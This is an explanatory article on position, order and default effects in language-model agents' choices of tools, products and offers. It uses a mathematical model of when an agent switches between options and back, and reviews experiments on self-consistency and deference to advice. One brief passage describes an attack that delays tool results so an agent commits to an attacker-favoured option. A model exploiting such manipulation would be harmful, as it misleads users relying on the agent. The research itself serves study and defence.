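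Real tools usually differ in several ways at once, which should make order matter less. In a test where two email tools differed in all four fields, the parameters affected the choice more than position did for each of the four models with precise estimates. Position still had an effect of 0.71 to 2.46 in log-odds, which means the first-listed tool would be chosen 67% to 92% of the time if everything else balanced out.

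Wang, whose experiments on praise in tool descriptions came up earlier, found a similar pattern. With two identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each called the first tool about 86% of the time and the second 14%, a gap of 72 points. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap fell to 47 points when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and to zero when only one tool covered the region or language in the request.

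As with judges, the same model can favour different positions in different tests. In an exploratory test by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. In the order-placing test by Li and colleagues, it called the first tool every time unless the parameters differed. The two studies used different tasks and descriptions, and neither shows which difference caused the change in preference.

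*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an older study that covers more tools, gave seven models ten sets of five interchangeable tools. It ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. It measured position bias as the share of choices that would have to move for every position to be chosen equally often. That share ranged from 17% for Qwen3 235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Models tended to rely on position in the sets where they had no clear favourite.

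### Products

Shopping agents have more information to base a choice on, since products come with prices, ratings and reviews. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. A model receives a screenshot and instructions to choose a product that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each type of product, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. They then estimated how much each of these affected the choice.

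Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. According to the estimates, if Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini.

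Position still mattered when the models read the same products as a plain text list, so the page layout wasn't the cause. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top after an update, so an agent's choice could change after an update even if the page stayed the same.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested models on choices between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines. One product came with a sales sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock," and its price was raised in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to see when the model would switch to the other. GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, only about 6 percentage points above an even split.

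That average understates how strong the order effect can be, because it includes many trials in which a large price difference determined the choice. When the sales sentence had little influence, the share rose to about 65%. In a separate test with no sales sentence and equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time.

Yet in highly price-sensitive models, a price difference of 3.2% or less was enough to cancel even this near-total preference. It took 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore reverse its choice on almost every exact tie but choose consistently once one option is slightly better.

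The study also shows that order can matter even when two options aren't alike. When the product with the "few left in stock" sentence came first, GPT-4o usually chose it until it cost 6.1% more than the other. When it came second, that threshold fell to 0.9%. At a premium between the two, such as 3%, swapping the products would reverse the model's usual choice. When the sentence instead described the product as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, swapping would reverse the choice at premiums from 10.1% to 16.2%. In that range, the products differed considerably in price and appeal, but the differences roughly cancelled out. The coding agent could be in the same position if library A were faster and library B had better documentation.

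Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used a setup closer to real shopping. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs, and could scroll and switch between tabs. It wrote out its reasoning and a short memory before each action, and finished by adding one product to the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on pairs of similar products, then on pairs with the same rating, and finally on same-rating pairs with the prices made equal too.

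The table shows some of the results. Each number is the chance of choosing a product when the agent views it first minus the chance when the agent views it second, in percentage points. This difference is twice the lean, so its absolute value is the lowest possible flip rate.

| Chooser | Similar products | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
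| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

When ratings and prices were equal, 13 of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect, and 12 of those 13 favoured the product they viewed second. So written reasoning and several steps of browsing don't remove the effect. The effect was small for GPT-5 and o3, two of the stronger reasoning models in the test, but not for the smaller versions of GPT-5.

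Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive than people to such cues, but the evidence for order is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Thirty people made 50 choices each, and their 4-point order effect was not statistically significant. However, they saw only the first kind of pair, on which just four of the 17 models had a significant order effect. Nobody tested people on the matched pairs, where the models' effects were largest. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a contrasting result. People and model-based agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and position bias was low for most models and higher for people.

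### The first offer to arrive

In all of these experiments, every option is available before the model chooses. An agent, however, may learn about library A at step 4 and library B at step 6, and it could commit to A before B appears. Even if it waits, anything it has written about A in the meantime will come before B's description in the prompt. *ChronosAttack* (2026) considers an attacker who delays some tools' results so that others arrive first and shape the agent's provisional choice.

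Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, compared the two kinds of order in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with agents acting for the businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers tested the effect of list position by putting three identical businesses in different positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

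The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Every model favoured the first proposal, accepting it in 60–100% of cases, while the acceptance rate for the third was often close to zero. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3% of the time.

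Bansal and colleagues call this a bias, but it differs from the position bias of a judge. The agents often seem to have taken the first acceptable offer without comparing it with the others. That is sensible if all the offers are equally good or waiting has serious drawbacks, but a mistake if a better offer would have arrived a moment later. Shuffling the list, a remedy for position bias, does not help an agent that acts before the list is complete.

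Stopping early makes a return reversal less likely at first, because the agent pays and moves on. But if the agent later asked for new proposals, a different business might reply first, and the agent might switch to it only because its reply arrived a few seconds sooner. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither the market nor the agents adapt to earlier purchases.

### Does the order change between an agent's steps?

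An agent can have a strong position bias and never reverse a choice if it always sees the options in the same order. The clearest documented case of the order changing is the Codex bug that Bolin mentions. Park (2025) explains the cause in *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*. Codex stored its MCP servers in a hash map, which doesn't keep its contents in a fixed order, so the order of the tools changed between turns of the same conversation. Park's fix sorts the tools by name.

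The July 2026 version of MCP recommends, but does not require, that a server return its tools in the same order each time unless the set of tools has changed (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The protocol's changelog lists this as a minor change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The stated purpose is to let programs reuse earlier work, as with the Codex fix, not to make the model's choices more stable. The recommendation wouldn't have prevented the Codex bug, which arose in the program that combined the servers' tools rather than in the servers.

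Tool lists can also change for legitimate reasons. An MCP server may add or remove tools during a conversation and notify the agent's program. If the program sorts tools by name, A and B stay in the same relative order, but a new tool could be listed before A, so that A is no longer first.

Some systems have too many tools to list in full. Blankenstein and colleagues describe a common solution, where a search picks the few tools that best match each request and puts only those in the prompt. The ranking depends on how the request is worded. If the coding agent searched for "download weather data" at step 4 and "fetch forecasts reliably" at step 11, A and B could switch places, or one of them could drop out of the list.

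Two proposals for making tool selection fairer would add to this variation. Wang suggests that tool directories randomise the order of their listings. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest narrowing the list to suitable tools and then picking one at random. Both would spread business more evenly among providers. But if an agent picked at random from five suitable tools at every step, it would switch tools about 80% of the time. To avoid this, it would have to pick once and keep the result.

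It is unclear how often any of this happens. Park reports that the order of tools changed, but not how often two similar tools swapped places or whether the model then called a different one. None of the studies discussed here measures how often search results, retrieved memories or web page elements change order between an agent's steps.

The choice experiments vary the order across separate trials and never follow one agent through a second decision, so they don't fill this gap. Li and colleagues recorded a single tool call and didn't run the tool. The ACES agent makes one choice from one screenshot, and the agents in Cherep and colleagues' study stop once a product is in the cart.

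An agent that rereads its options during a real task would also often see a different prompt from the one in a swap test. If an agent like Codex reads the descriptions of libraries A and B with A first, then rereads them at step 11 with B first, the earlier descriptions are normally still in the prompt, so the model sees both orders at once.

The list of available tools, by contrast, has a fixed place near the start of the prompt, so a new order completely replaces the old one. The Codex bug was therefore closer to a swap test than rereading would be, although the record of the agent's earlier tool calls would still appear after the reordered list.

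## What has to change between steps for a model to choose A, then B, then A?

The experiments described so far measure single choices, so they can't show how often an agent returns to an option it has left. A small mathematical model can at least show what this would take. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it isn't fitted to any agent's behaviour. Each time the agent compares A and B, it chooses A if the following total is positive, and B otherwise:

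m + b·s + h·c + noise

- m is the margin for A, in log-odds. It is negative if the agent favours B.
- b is the effect of position, positive if the agent favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second.
- s is +1 when A comes first in the list and −1 when B does.
- h is the pull of the earlier choice. A positive h favours repeating it.
- c is +1 if the agent chose A last time and −1 if it chose B. At the first decision there is no earlier choice, so c is 0.
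- The noise stands for the random draw.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's log-odds as the difference between two answers' scores plus or minus a constant for position, the same form as m + b·s. It fits this form to the verdicts that weren't ties, out of more than 410,000 from 21 judges, and finds that the constant differs between judges in both size and sign. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that adding such a constant lowers prediction error on unseen questions by 14–23% on four datasets, far more than adding a term for answer length or for a judge's preference for its own model family.

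In their estimates, converted to log-odds, six of the 18 judges in one dataset had a position effect at least as strong as b = 1, at which a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The effect was about 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.4 for GPT-OSS-120b. Three judges favoured the second position, most strongly Llama-4-Scout, at about −1.8.

The h·c term has a precedent in work on repeated games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) adds a "repetition bias" to the log-odds of whichever action a model took last. The size of h probably varies a lot between models, since GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of debates in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), compared with 28–41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and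 Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Framing affects the total the same way order does. If one wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A and another subtracts 0.5, the wording has the same effect as a b of 0.5. When order and wording change together, their effects can cancel out or add up. If they add up, two effects that are each too weak to change the choice alone may change it together.

### Fixed and alternating orders

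Suppose first that there is no noise and that h is zero or positive. If the order and wording never change, m + b·s is the same at every step. If it is positive, the agent chooses A, and any positive h then pushes it further toward A. If it is negative, the same happens with B. There is no return reversal, however large b is, because a position bias strong enough to make the agent pick the worse option does so at every step.

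In an experiment that kept the order of two options fixed, three models rarely switched between them at temperature zero. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had the models play a game in which a space explorer visits Planet X or Planet Y in each of 100 rounds. The instructions always named X first, and the models almost always started there. In the version where both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of the rounds in which they found nothing, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. That works out to roughly two to seven switches in 100 rounds, compared with about 50 for a player choosing at random.

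Each round adds a result to the prompt, so the rounds aren't strictly re-decisions. The prompt also lists the earlier choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a fixed order from that of h. It does show that a strong initial preference for the first option can coexist with very little switching.

Suppose the order alternates, with A first, then B, then A, and the agent slightly favours A, so that m is positive, but also favours the first slot. It has just chosen A and now sees B first. The total is m − b + h, so it switches to B only if b is greater than h + m. At the next step A is first again and the last choice was B, so the total is m + b − h. This is positive if b is greater than h − m, which is true of any agent that made the first switch, so the agent goes back to A.

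The same reasoning works if the agent favours B or the second slot, as long as the formula uses the sizes of m and b and ignores their signs. With an alternating order and no noise, a return reversal occurs exactly when

|b| > h + |m|

An order flip requires only that |b| > |m|. A pair can therefore flip in a swap test, where each comparison is made in a fresh conversation, even if an agent that can see its earlier choice would not switch from A to B and back to A.

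Below this bound, the agent's behavior depends on h. If |b| lies between |h − |m|| and h + |m|, the agent will leave the worse option when the better one comes first, but it won't leave the better option when the worse one comes first, so it switches at most once. If h is greater than |b| + |m|, the agent never leaves its first choice, even if that is the worse option. If |b| is smaller than |m| − h, it chooses the better option at every step, whatever the order.

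The table shows three of these cases, with b = 1 and m = 0.4 throughout.

| h | Choices if A is first at step 1 | Choices if B is first at step 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, B, A, B | B, A, B, A | Returns again and again |
| 0.8 | A, A, A, A | B, A, A, A | Settles on A |
| 1.6 | A, A, A, A | B, B, B, B | Keeps its first choice |

With h = 0.8, for example, an agent that sees B first at step 1 gets a total of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and picks B. At step 2, A is first and the total is 0.4 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the agent switches to A. At step 3, B is first again, but the total is 0.4 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.2, which is just high enough for the agent to stay with A.

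A swap test would show an order flip in all three rows, because b is greater than m in each. Only the agent in the first row returns to an option it has left. The agent in the middle row does best because it avoids returns but can still correct a bad start. An agent can do both when h lies between |b| − |m| and |b| + |m|, which is 0.6 to 1.4 in this example. This range narrows as the options get closer in quality, but being stuck with the worse one also does less harm.

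Returning to A also requires two changes in presentation, one to move the agent away from A and another to bring it back. For example, if the framing of a long task gradually shifts toward cost, the agent may switch from the better-documented library to the cheaper one, but it won't switch back unless the emphasis changes again.

Losing the record of a choice, even for one step, can remove the protection that h provides. Suppose the agent with h = 0.8 has chosen A, but the conversation grows too long and a program like Codex shortens it, dropping the record of that choice. At the next comparison, B is listed first and no earlier choice is in view, so the total is −0.6 and the agent picks B. At the following step, the record shows B and A is listed first, which gives 0.6, so the agent goes back to A, even though h is usually large enough to prevent a full return.

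### When the last choice sets the order

So far the order has changed independently of what the agent chose. In practice a program might list the installed library first, or sort tools by how recently the agent used them. The option it chose last then always comes first, so s equals c and the total becomes

m + (b + h)·c

A first-slot bias now has the same effect as a larger h. With b = 1, m = 0.4 and h = 0, the agent sticks with whichever option it happened to choose at the start, because the program keeps putting that option first and the agent keeps picking the first item. An observer could easily mistake this for choice-supportive bias, although the agent gives no weight to having made the choice.

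With a second-slot bias, b is negative and works against h. If |b| exceeds the same bound as before, h + |m|, the agent rejects whatever it chose last. Suppose b is −1.8, about the value for Llama-4-Scout, with m = 0.4 and h = 0.8, so that h + b = −1.0. After choosing A, the total is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the agent picks B. After choosing B, the total is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so it picks A. The agent therefore alternates at every step, and nothing outside the agent and its program has to reorder the list.

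If the program instead puts the last choice at the bottom, as a tool directory might do to spread business among providers, the effects of the two biases swap. A second-slot bias would then keep the agent on the same tool, while a first-slot bias above the bound would make it change tools at every step. If the list is sorted by name, the last choice doesn't affect the order of A and B. Predicting whether an agent will reverse itself therefore requires knowing both which slot it favours and how its program orders the list.

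### When the order is random

A search engine or an unsorted list may put either option first at random. Suppose again that there is no noise, h is zero, and the pair is order-sensitive (|b| > |m|). The order then determines the choice, so each choice is like a fair coin toss.

Over n steps there are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of choices. A sequence contains no return if the agent never switches or switches exactly once. There are two sequences with no switch, all A and all B. A single switch can fall in any of the n − 1 gaps between steps and go in either direction, which gives 2(n − 1) more. The total without a return is therefore 2n, and the chance of at least one return is

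1 − 2n/2ⁿ

This comes to 25% for three steps, 50% for four, 69% for five and 98% for ten.

Only order-sensitive pairs behave this way. In Mazur's later test of near-identical stories, the median model flipped on about 41% of pairs. If 41% of an agent's decisions are order-sensitive and the rest never change, the agent will switch away from a choice and back on about 10% of all decisions within three steps (0.41 × 0.25) and about 40% within ten. The share cannot exceed 41%, however long the agent runs.

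These figures assume a new random order at each step, but real lists may change less often. If A and B have a 10% chance of swapping places between steps, a model choosing between an order-sensitive pair has a 1% chance of returning to its first choice within three steps and about a 23% chance within ten. The swap rate is the least certain number in this calculation, because none of the agent studies discussed earlier measured how often two options swap places during a task.

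### Adding noise

Noise makes returns possible even when nothing in the prompt changes. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the usual assumption when working in log-odds, the agent chooses A with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where t is the total without the noise. With b = 1, m = 0.4 and h = 0, it picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when B does.

Suppose the order alternates over three steps, with A first in steps 1 and 3. The chance of the sequence A, B, A is 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80, or about 42%. The opposite sequence, B, A, B, adds about 1%, so the chance of a return is 43%. If A stays first throughout, the chance of a return is 16%, all of it due to the random draw. The next table shows the same calculation for larger values of h.

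| h | Alternating order, no noise | Alternating order, with noise | A always first, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always returns | 43% | 16% |
| 0.3 | Always returns | 35% | 12% |
| 0.8 | Never returns | 24% | 6% |
| 1.6 | Never returns | 10% | 2% |

The sharp bound between the second and third rows becomes a gradual decline. A larger h makes returns less likely but doesn't rule them out, and an agent can return even when b is well below the bound. Comparing the last two columns shows how much the changing order contributes.

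The margin has a larger effect than any of this. If m is 4 instead of 0.4 and h is zero, the chance of a return in three steps with an alternating order falls from 43% to about 5%.

Averaging the agent's probabilities over the two orders and converting the result to log-odds also underestimates the margin. In the example, the average of 80% and 35% is 58%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.32, not 0.4. Liu and colleagues show that for close pairs this method shrinks the estimate by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the difference between the shares of choices that go to the first and second slots when the options are equally good. With b = 1, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the factor is only 0.36. The pairs then look closer than they are, and a forecast based on these estimates predicts too many returns. Averaging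 the log-odds, as in the definition of the margin, avoids the problem.

### Why an average flip rate can mislead

An average flip rate doesn't show whether many pairs flip occasionally or a few pairs flip all the time, and that difference matters for predicting returns to an earlier choice.

If the order is random and earlier choices don't influence later ones, a flip rate of 41% could arise in two extreme ways. In the first, 41% of pairs flip whenever the order changes and the rest never do. In the second, every pair has a 41% chance of flipping each time the order changes. The order changes between consecutive steps half the time, so in the second case the agent switches at each step with probability 0.205. The table shows the share of decisions that contain at least one return.

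| Steps | The same 41% of pairs always flip | Every pair flips 41% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 28% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 58% |
| 20 | 41% | 92% |

In practice, flips are often concentrated in a minority of uncertain pairs, as they were in Denney and DiGiuseppe's test of JEV. Applying the average flip rate to every decision would therefore greatly overstate how many decisions ever go from A to B and back to A in a long task. Over just a few steps, it would understate that number, because a pair that has flipped once is likely to flip again as soon as the order changes back.

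The expected number of switches is the same in both columns, but concentration changes how many decisions they affect. An agent with a low average flip rate may therefore stick with nearly all its decisions and waste a lot of effort on one or two.

### What the switching costs

If an order-sensitive pair appears in random order and h = 0, the model has an even chance of switching between any two consecutive steps. Over n steps, the expected number of switches is (n − 1)/2, and the expected time spent on them is that number times the time each switch takes. If the coding agent compares its two libraries at ten steps and each rewrite takes 20 minutes, it will on average make 4.5 switches and spend 90 minutes on them. If the order alternates instead, it will switch nine times and spend three hours.

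Later switches may also take more work, because more of the program depends on the library by then. Suppose a switch at the second step takes one unit of work, a switch at the third takes two, and so on. The expected total over n steps is then n(n − 1)/4 units. For ten steps, that is 22.5 units, compared with 4.5 if every switch takes one unit.

The agent gets almost nothing for this work if the libraries are as close as it judges them to be.

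Each switch takes the coding agent time and adds to its computing costs, so it can lose without anyone offering it a trade. Alex, the computer buyer with cyclic preferences, loses only by accepting trades. The agent can lose even if nobody is trying to exploit it or knows that the order of the list is changing.

An agent that takes into account the work of rewriting its program has a good reason to stay with the library it chose earlier. If that work counts for 0.8 in log-odds against whichever library the agent isn't using, the result is the same as in the h = 0.8 row above, and the agent settles on one library. So h can include a sensible reluctance to redo work as well as choice-supportive bias, and we can't tell the two apart from the agent's choices alone.

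### A robot between two corridors

The same pattern can arise without a language model. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot that must cross a small grid of cells to reach a goal. An obstacle creates two routes of exactly equal cost, one starting with a step to the right and the other with a step up. The robot replans at every clock tick and follows whichever route currently appears to have the lower cost.

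Because the routes are tied, a trivial difference decides between them. It might be a rounding error, the order in which the route-finding program stores its candidates, or a slight change in the weight the robot gives to saving energy as its battery runs down. The preferred first step can then alternate between right and up, although nothing on the map has changed. In a second example, the program scores two long corridors within about 1% of each other, and the robot enters one, turns back for the other, and never gets far down either. Both examples are constructed, so they don't show how often robots do this.

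In the model, m is close to zero and h is zero, so even a tiny b exceeds the bound. The storage order of the candidate routes corresponds directly to the order of options in a prompt.

Another cause on Howard's list corresponds to a negative h. Some robots temporarily penalize the cell they have just crossed, which makes their current route look slightly worse at the next tick. An agent without noise can alternate under an unchanged presentation only if h is negative. It does so when the push away from its last choice exceeds the absolute value of m + b·s.

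Howard also gives an example in which the robot's position changes with each choice, as a choice-dependent order would. The robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A's neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the 0.3 cell, B. B's neighbours are A, at 0.1, and two cells at 0.4, so the robot moves back to A. It repeats this forever because each move determines the options for the next one.

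Repeated switching can cause physical harm as well as waste time. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) considers robots that can take different kinds of route around moving obstacles, such as passing a pedestrian on the left or on the right. It warns that switching often between them can lead to collisions, even if the robot picks the path it rates best at every moment. A robot that starts to pass on the left and then switches to the right may head straight towards the pedestrian.

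Howard's remedies are to commit the robot to a route for a few steps, or to let it switch only when the new route is better by a set margin. The second is equivalent to raising h. The planner in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* has an adjustable setting for the same purpose, which ranges from always keeping the previous kind of route to always taking the path with the lowest objective value.

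*FORTE* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a planner that keeps the previous path while the risk stays below a fixed threshold, and considers other kinds of route only when the risk exceeds it. This differs from a large h because the robot doesn't compare the two routes while the current one is acceptable, so a small change in their relative merit can't make it switch.

None of these remedies would help with a loop that Howard describes from a drive in the Czech Republic. Road closures forced the driver off the motorway, but the satnav kept selecting the closed route, so the car kept circling the same stretch. The satnav's preference never changed, although from outside the car looked like a robot hesitating between two corridors. The satnav had not accounted for the closure, and giving more weight to its earlier choice would only have sent the driver back to the closed road.

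## What happens when the model reconsiders and can see its earlier choice?

In the model above, when there is no noise and the order of the options alternates, an agent switches back and forth only if the position effect exceeds h plus the size of the margin, where h is the pull of the agent's earlier choice. A swap test can't measure h, so a researcher has to ask the same question twice and vary whether the language model can see its first answer.

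### The first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, labelled a and b. A second prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also introduced an adviser, supposedly another language model, and stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave "neutral advice", in which "xx" replaced the adviser's answer. The model then gave a final answer.

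The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its opinion and accuracy. They tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and visibility. The table gives the share of final answers that differed from the first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

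The 12% follows from the other figures, since the three hidden rates have to average 32.5%.

Neutral advice is the closest case to asking the model to decide again, because it learns nothing new about the city. The model never changed its first answer when it could see it, but when that answer was hidden, about one final answer in eight was different. The researchers attributed those changes to random sampling and small differences between the two prompts.

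The fall in the rate under opposing advice, from 85.0% to 39.2%, puts h at roughly 2.2 in log-odds. A regression in the paper puts the effect of seeing the answer at 3.4, apparently on the same scale. Both estimates are larger than the position effects mentioned earlier, about 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.8 for Llama-4-Scout. If h were this large for those judges too, they would not alternate between two options without noise, however close the options were.

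That assumption is doubtful, and not only because the models and tasks differ. The two latitudes kept their letters and their order throughout, so the model could stay consistent by repeating either the latitude or the letter. When options swap places, repeating the label no longer means repeating the choice. If a coding agent sees that it answered "Option 1" at step 4 and gives the same answer at step 11, after the options have swapped places, it has switched libraries. A pull towards the old label would then cause reversals instead of preventing them, so h would be negative.

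A follow-up experiment shows that Gemma uses the question, and doesn't just copy its visible first answer, when it reconsiders. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and a correct one 8.8% of the time. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, even though the question was trivial. If it were choosing between two nearly equal libraries, it would have much less reason to switch from a label it had already used.

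### Its own answer or someone else's

One possible explanation for the pull is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. The first answer is in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall the city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with invented cities, whose latitudes they listed in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). This version is also closer to the coding agent's situation, because the agent has the library descriptions in its prompt.

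When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size, seeing that answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model chose a different answer 33.2% of the time when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The evidential value of the two answers would justify the opposite. If the model rereads the same facts, its own earlier answer adds almost no information, since it can work out the same probabilities again. Another model's answer is more informative because the two models may make different mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the cause is a drive for self-consistency rather than a general tendency to anchor on any visible answer.

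The way an agent's history describes a past choice may therefore affect whether the agent keeps it. In an intact conversation, the choice of library A appears as the agent's own tool call. If a program shortens the conversation, the history might say only that the project uses A, and if a second agent takes over the work, it might read that a colleague chose A. The prompt would still include the fact, but the pull toward A could be weaker or gone. None of these experiments tested summaries or handovers, so this is a guess based on the result about attribution.

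Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to a and b, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy. Under neutral advice, its average confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, and 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. If an agent reports more confidence in library A at step 11 than at step 4, the increase may come only from seeing that it picked A earlier.

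GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, showed the same bias towards a visible answer.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment found an opposite weakness. Gemma gave far too much weight to an adviser who disagreed.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends B. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its 4-to-1 odds on A by 0.3/0.7, which gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. It should become less confident but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to B. Supportive advice moved its confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount.

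The model even responded to advice that was no better than chance. When an adviser who was right half the time on two-answer questions disagreed and the model's first answer was hidden, the model changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Overreacting to disagreement could produce a return reversal on its own. If a second adviser in the example, just as reliable as the first, then recommends A, the two recommendations cancel out. A model that followed Bayes' rule would favor A throughout and end up back at 80%. A model that overreacts by a factor of 2.58 would already have switched to B, with 63% confidence, after the first recommendation. The second adviser contradicts that choice, and the same overreaction lowers the model's confidence in B to about 10%, so it returns to A. For the coding agent, the advisers might be two forum posts that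 it finds at steps 11 and 19.

The model is less likely to change its first answer when it can see it, but it still did so after 39.2% of disagreements. If a second disagreement changed the answer as often as the first, the model would switch and then switch back in about 15% of cases. The experiment included only one round of advice, so it can't confirm that figure. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential.

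### Options marked as the default

An agent's earlier choice is often recorded indirectly. For example, a settings file may list library A as the default, or a form may have A already filled in.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested how strongly such labels attract models. In their game, the player chose among several baskets of hidden prizes, and could first spend points to reveal how many of one prize a basket held. In half the games, the program began by offering one basket as the default. People in an earlier study chose that basket 51% of the time without the default label and 88% of the time with it. With the label, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did.

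Taking the default was usually sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes. The offer raised GPT-4o's average earnings from 163 to 180 points, and perfect play would earn about 184. An acceptance rate of 100% is therefore consistent with playing well. The concern is that the models accepted a poor default about as readily as a good one.

Another version of the game tested whether players would abandon a choice. After the player had picked one of five baskets, the program suggested a sixth and revealed only the largest number in it. People switched to the new basket 34% of the time. Most of the models switched more often, although o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so only 13–15% of the time. Some of these switches were to a worse basket, but switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the player couldn't see everything in either basket. As with the disagreeing adviser, many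 models often abandoned their earlier choice after a one-sided suggestion.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models, six of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. They found that the effect of a default depends heavily on its wording. In one of their games, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, which loses value if they take too many. The prompt stated a default number as the player's extraction for the round, then added one of four sentences about it. The researchers measured how much the default raised the probability the model gave to that number.

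| Sentence after the default | Shared pool | Second game, contributing to a common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the player can change it | +53 points | +41 points |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | +70 points | +43 points |
| Shown by default, and the player should select any number they prefer | +42 points | +15 points |
| Suggested by the system, and the player should choose their preferred number | +70 points | +32 points |

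Individual models shifted much more than these averages. When the default was to take 18 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B gave that number a probability of 0.99 or more with three of the sentences and 0.00 with the sentence that stressed free choice. When the default was 26, which no strategy for the game supports, Qwen3.5-9B's probability of taking 26 fell from 0.90 with the "pre-filled" sentence to 0.00 with the free-choice sentence.

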